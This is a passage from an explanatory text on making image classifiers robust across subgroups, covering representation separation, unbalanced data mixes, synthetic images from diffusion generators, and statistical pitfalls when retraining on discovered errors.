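| Patient's race | Chest X-rays | −0.3 |

The same attribute can matter in one task and not in another, as the results for sex show. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it consistently predicted how much its share would matter. The separation between groups in the model's internal representation was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues measure it with the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance between two groups with the same label is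 at most ε, they prove that two models using the representation satisfy

difference in accuracy on a group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.05 and equal overall accuracy, changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 10 points. In a representation that contains only 2 × colour + shape, the distance between white and black dogs is about 0.95 with the spread assumed earlier, so the formula sets no useful limit and adding white dogs may help a lot. In a representation of shape alone, the distance would be zero and adding white dogs would make no difference.

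In one experiment, Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had already trained on both red and green digits, and its accuracy on them hardly depended on which colour the fine-tuning data contained. The model that Fang and colleagues found to fail on green digits had only ever trained on red. A subgroup that is missing from fine-tuning may therefore need no new examples if earlier training covered it. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, accuracy again fell more on left-out groups that were well separated.

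The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is weaker. Training a model to bring the groups closer together reduced the separation by about 13%, but the effect of a group's share on accuracy was already small and fell only from 0.01 to 0.00. Measuring separation requires labelled examples of the subgroup, and small samples make the separation look larger than it is. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid collecting data from marginalised groups, and that comparing white with non-white patients can hide differences among non-white patients.

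If new examples do matter, the developer may not need equal numbers from every group. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for a wide range of mixes of four groups. The balanced mix averaged 92.1% accuracy across groups, and a tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%. They then trained networks on 343 mixes of each of four real or partly synthetic datasets. Many unbalanced mixes matched the balanced one, and some beat it.

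However, the smallest share of any group in these 343 mixes was about 1.6%, so the experiments support relaxing the balance between groups but not leaving one out. They also give a reason not to repeat a few rare examples until the groups are equal in size. On one set of bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% without oversampling, 36.6% with oversampling to equal numbers, and 54.1% with oversampling towards an unbalanced mix chosen using the theory.

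### Generating the missing examples

A developer with too few pictures of white dogs can make more with an image generator. Interpolation methods such as SMOTE can't create a white dog by combining pictures of black dogs, but the web pictures used to train an image generator probably include many white dogs. The developer still has to know that white dogs are missing in order to request them.

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) adapted Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce chest scans from prompts that specify the patient's age, sex and COVID-19 status. They then trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 and scored them on ten groups defined by age and sex, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

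| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| The same, mixed with 40,000 synthetic images | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic images first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The synthetic images were spread evenly over the groups. When there were few real images, training on the synthetic images first and then the real ones worked much better than mixing the two. Mixed training needed about 20,000 real images before its average score passed that of training on the full real dataset.

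Ibrahim and colleagues describe the last row as a hundredfold reduction in the real data needed. That counts only the classifier's data and leaves out the 62,829 other real images from the same source used to train the generator. A hospital with 585 scans and no such generator could not repeat the result. The prompts were also only partly effective. A separate classifier recognised the requested sex in about 85% of the synthetic images but the requested age group in only 33% to 37%, where guessing would give 20%.

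Other methods learn from images of the subgroup instead of a description. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned generators on each training group, pretrained a classifier on balanced data from those generators, and then fine-tuned it on real images. This performed about as well as Group DRO, and better when the dataset was more severely biased. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) also generates images for under-represented groups, but keeps them close to the original data to preserve accuracy on the other groups. It reports better results than methods that only change the training objective. Fine-tuning a generator on a group requires at least some images of that group.

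*Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, a method that does not use group names. It trains a network on unlabelled images and finds images that are far from their 100 nearest neighbours in the network's features. It picks 500 of these, generates five variants of each, adds the variants to the data and continues training. Across five sources of data, average accuracy on seven tasks rose by 2.4 to 10.6 points. BRIDGE's models received about 1.5 times as many training updates in that comparison, but a second type of network still gained 2.0 to 2.8 points when updates were equal. In one test, generated images did as well as real images that the researchers had withheld, with average accuracies of 41.5% and 40.7%.

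BRIDGE skips the most isolated 1% of images, because many are corrupted or hard to vary faithfully. Choosing the most isolated images instead lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Skipping them makes sense for average accuracy, but a lone white dog could be in that 1%, or could sit so close to the white cats that it doesn't look isolated. The variants can change an image's colour, so a variant of a black dog might occasionally be white, but the method doesn't aim for this.

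Some generators are designed to produce images of groups missing from their training data by combining attributes that were in it. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) applies this to chest X-rays. Across 48 ways of training a classifier, the median gain from using its images instead of those from another generator, RoentGen-v2, was positive for all ten sex, race and age groups on two datasets. This comparison doesn't establish how well synthetic X-rays replace real ones.

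A generator can also reproduce the gap it is supposed to fill. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, point out that a generator that accurately imitates biased data will have the same bias, and that some kinds of generator drop rare groups entirely while their overall quality scores stay high. Ibrahim and colleagues found that classifiers scored about 0.12 lower when the synthetic images followed the demographic mix of the real data than when they were balanced.

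Bi and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to reweight the generator's training data using a small unbiased reference set. Reweighting can't by itself restore a group that has no images in that data. Another remedy is to train the generator on outside data. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) discusses medical generators trained on external collections that include unlabelled images from the deployment setting. Mixing their output with real images can make classifiers more consistent across groups and better at new hospitals, but the synthetic images may introduce new biases. For patients who never see a doctor, there may be no outside collection to use.

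A generator that can produce white dogs may still produce them with too little variety. Many systems have a guidance setting that makes images match the prompt more closely, and Bi and colleagues note that raising it can reduce variation within a group. Adding a thousand images of white dogs on similar sofas would recreate the problem in the worked example.

These measurements all come from images. A developer who asks a language model for training texts must likewise name the subgroup, and the model may write poor examples of it. GPT-3.5's difficulty with reclaimed slurs, for example, would be as much of a problem in training data as it was in tests.

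### How retraining on discovered errors goes wrong

A developer may be tempted to save time by training only on the errors that a search has found. Suppose the model has weights k(2, 1), and the developer continues training on white dogs and black cats alone. Each of these pushes the weights in the direction (−2, 1), so after a total push of m the weights are (2k − 2m, k + m). The two kinds of animal then have these scores:

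white dog: 3k − 5m

white cat: 5k − 3m

Once m exceeds 0.6k, the white dog's score turns negative and the model labels it correctly. But if m exceeds 1.67k, the white cat's score also turns negative, and the model labels white cats as dogs because it has replaced one colour rule with the opposite one. If the model was 99% confident about its original training animals, this reversal happens when its confidence about the corrected animals reaches about 99.3%. On a test set containing only the discovered errors, the model would appear to improve steadily throughout. A test set with all four kinds of animal would reveal the reversal, and mixing the original photographs into the new training data prevents it.

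A search can also return unusual examples, because workers earn the largest bonuses for the most extreme errors. A worker might earn more for a white dog in a cat costume than for an ordinary white dog. A large network can memorise such cases by their peculiarities, as the model in the worked example did with the sofa, without getting better at classifying ordinary white dogs. Fang and colleagues warn of a related problem with their own method, which uses the few uncovered examples for both training and validation. This can hide overfitting and make the developer too optimistic about the uncovered part of deployment.

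Retraining can appear to work when it has changed nothing. Suppose a developer checks 200 groups of 20 examples each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every group. By chance, about nine groups will have error rates of 25% or more. The developer retrains on those nine groups and tests the model on new examples from them. The error rate is now about 10%, as it would have been without retraining. To measure the effect of retraining, the developer should test the old and new models on the same fresh examples.

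Those examples should come from a different search. If workers find 50 white dogs on one breeder's website and the developer trains on 40 and tests on the other 10, a perfect score may only mean that the model recognises that breeder's dogs. Ten examples are also too few. Even if they were a random sample of white dogs, ten correct answers would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is at most 26%. With 100 correct answers out of 100, that limit falls to 3%.

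Synthetic images could enlarge the test set, but a model trained on images from the same generator may score well by recognising the generator's quirks. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by testing synthetic images on classifiers trained only on real scans. The groups ranked in the same order by classifier performance on the synthetic images as on a large real test set. For groups with very few real scans, the synthetic images also gave more accurate estimates of performance than a small real test set did, but for well-represented groups the small real set was more accurate.
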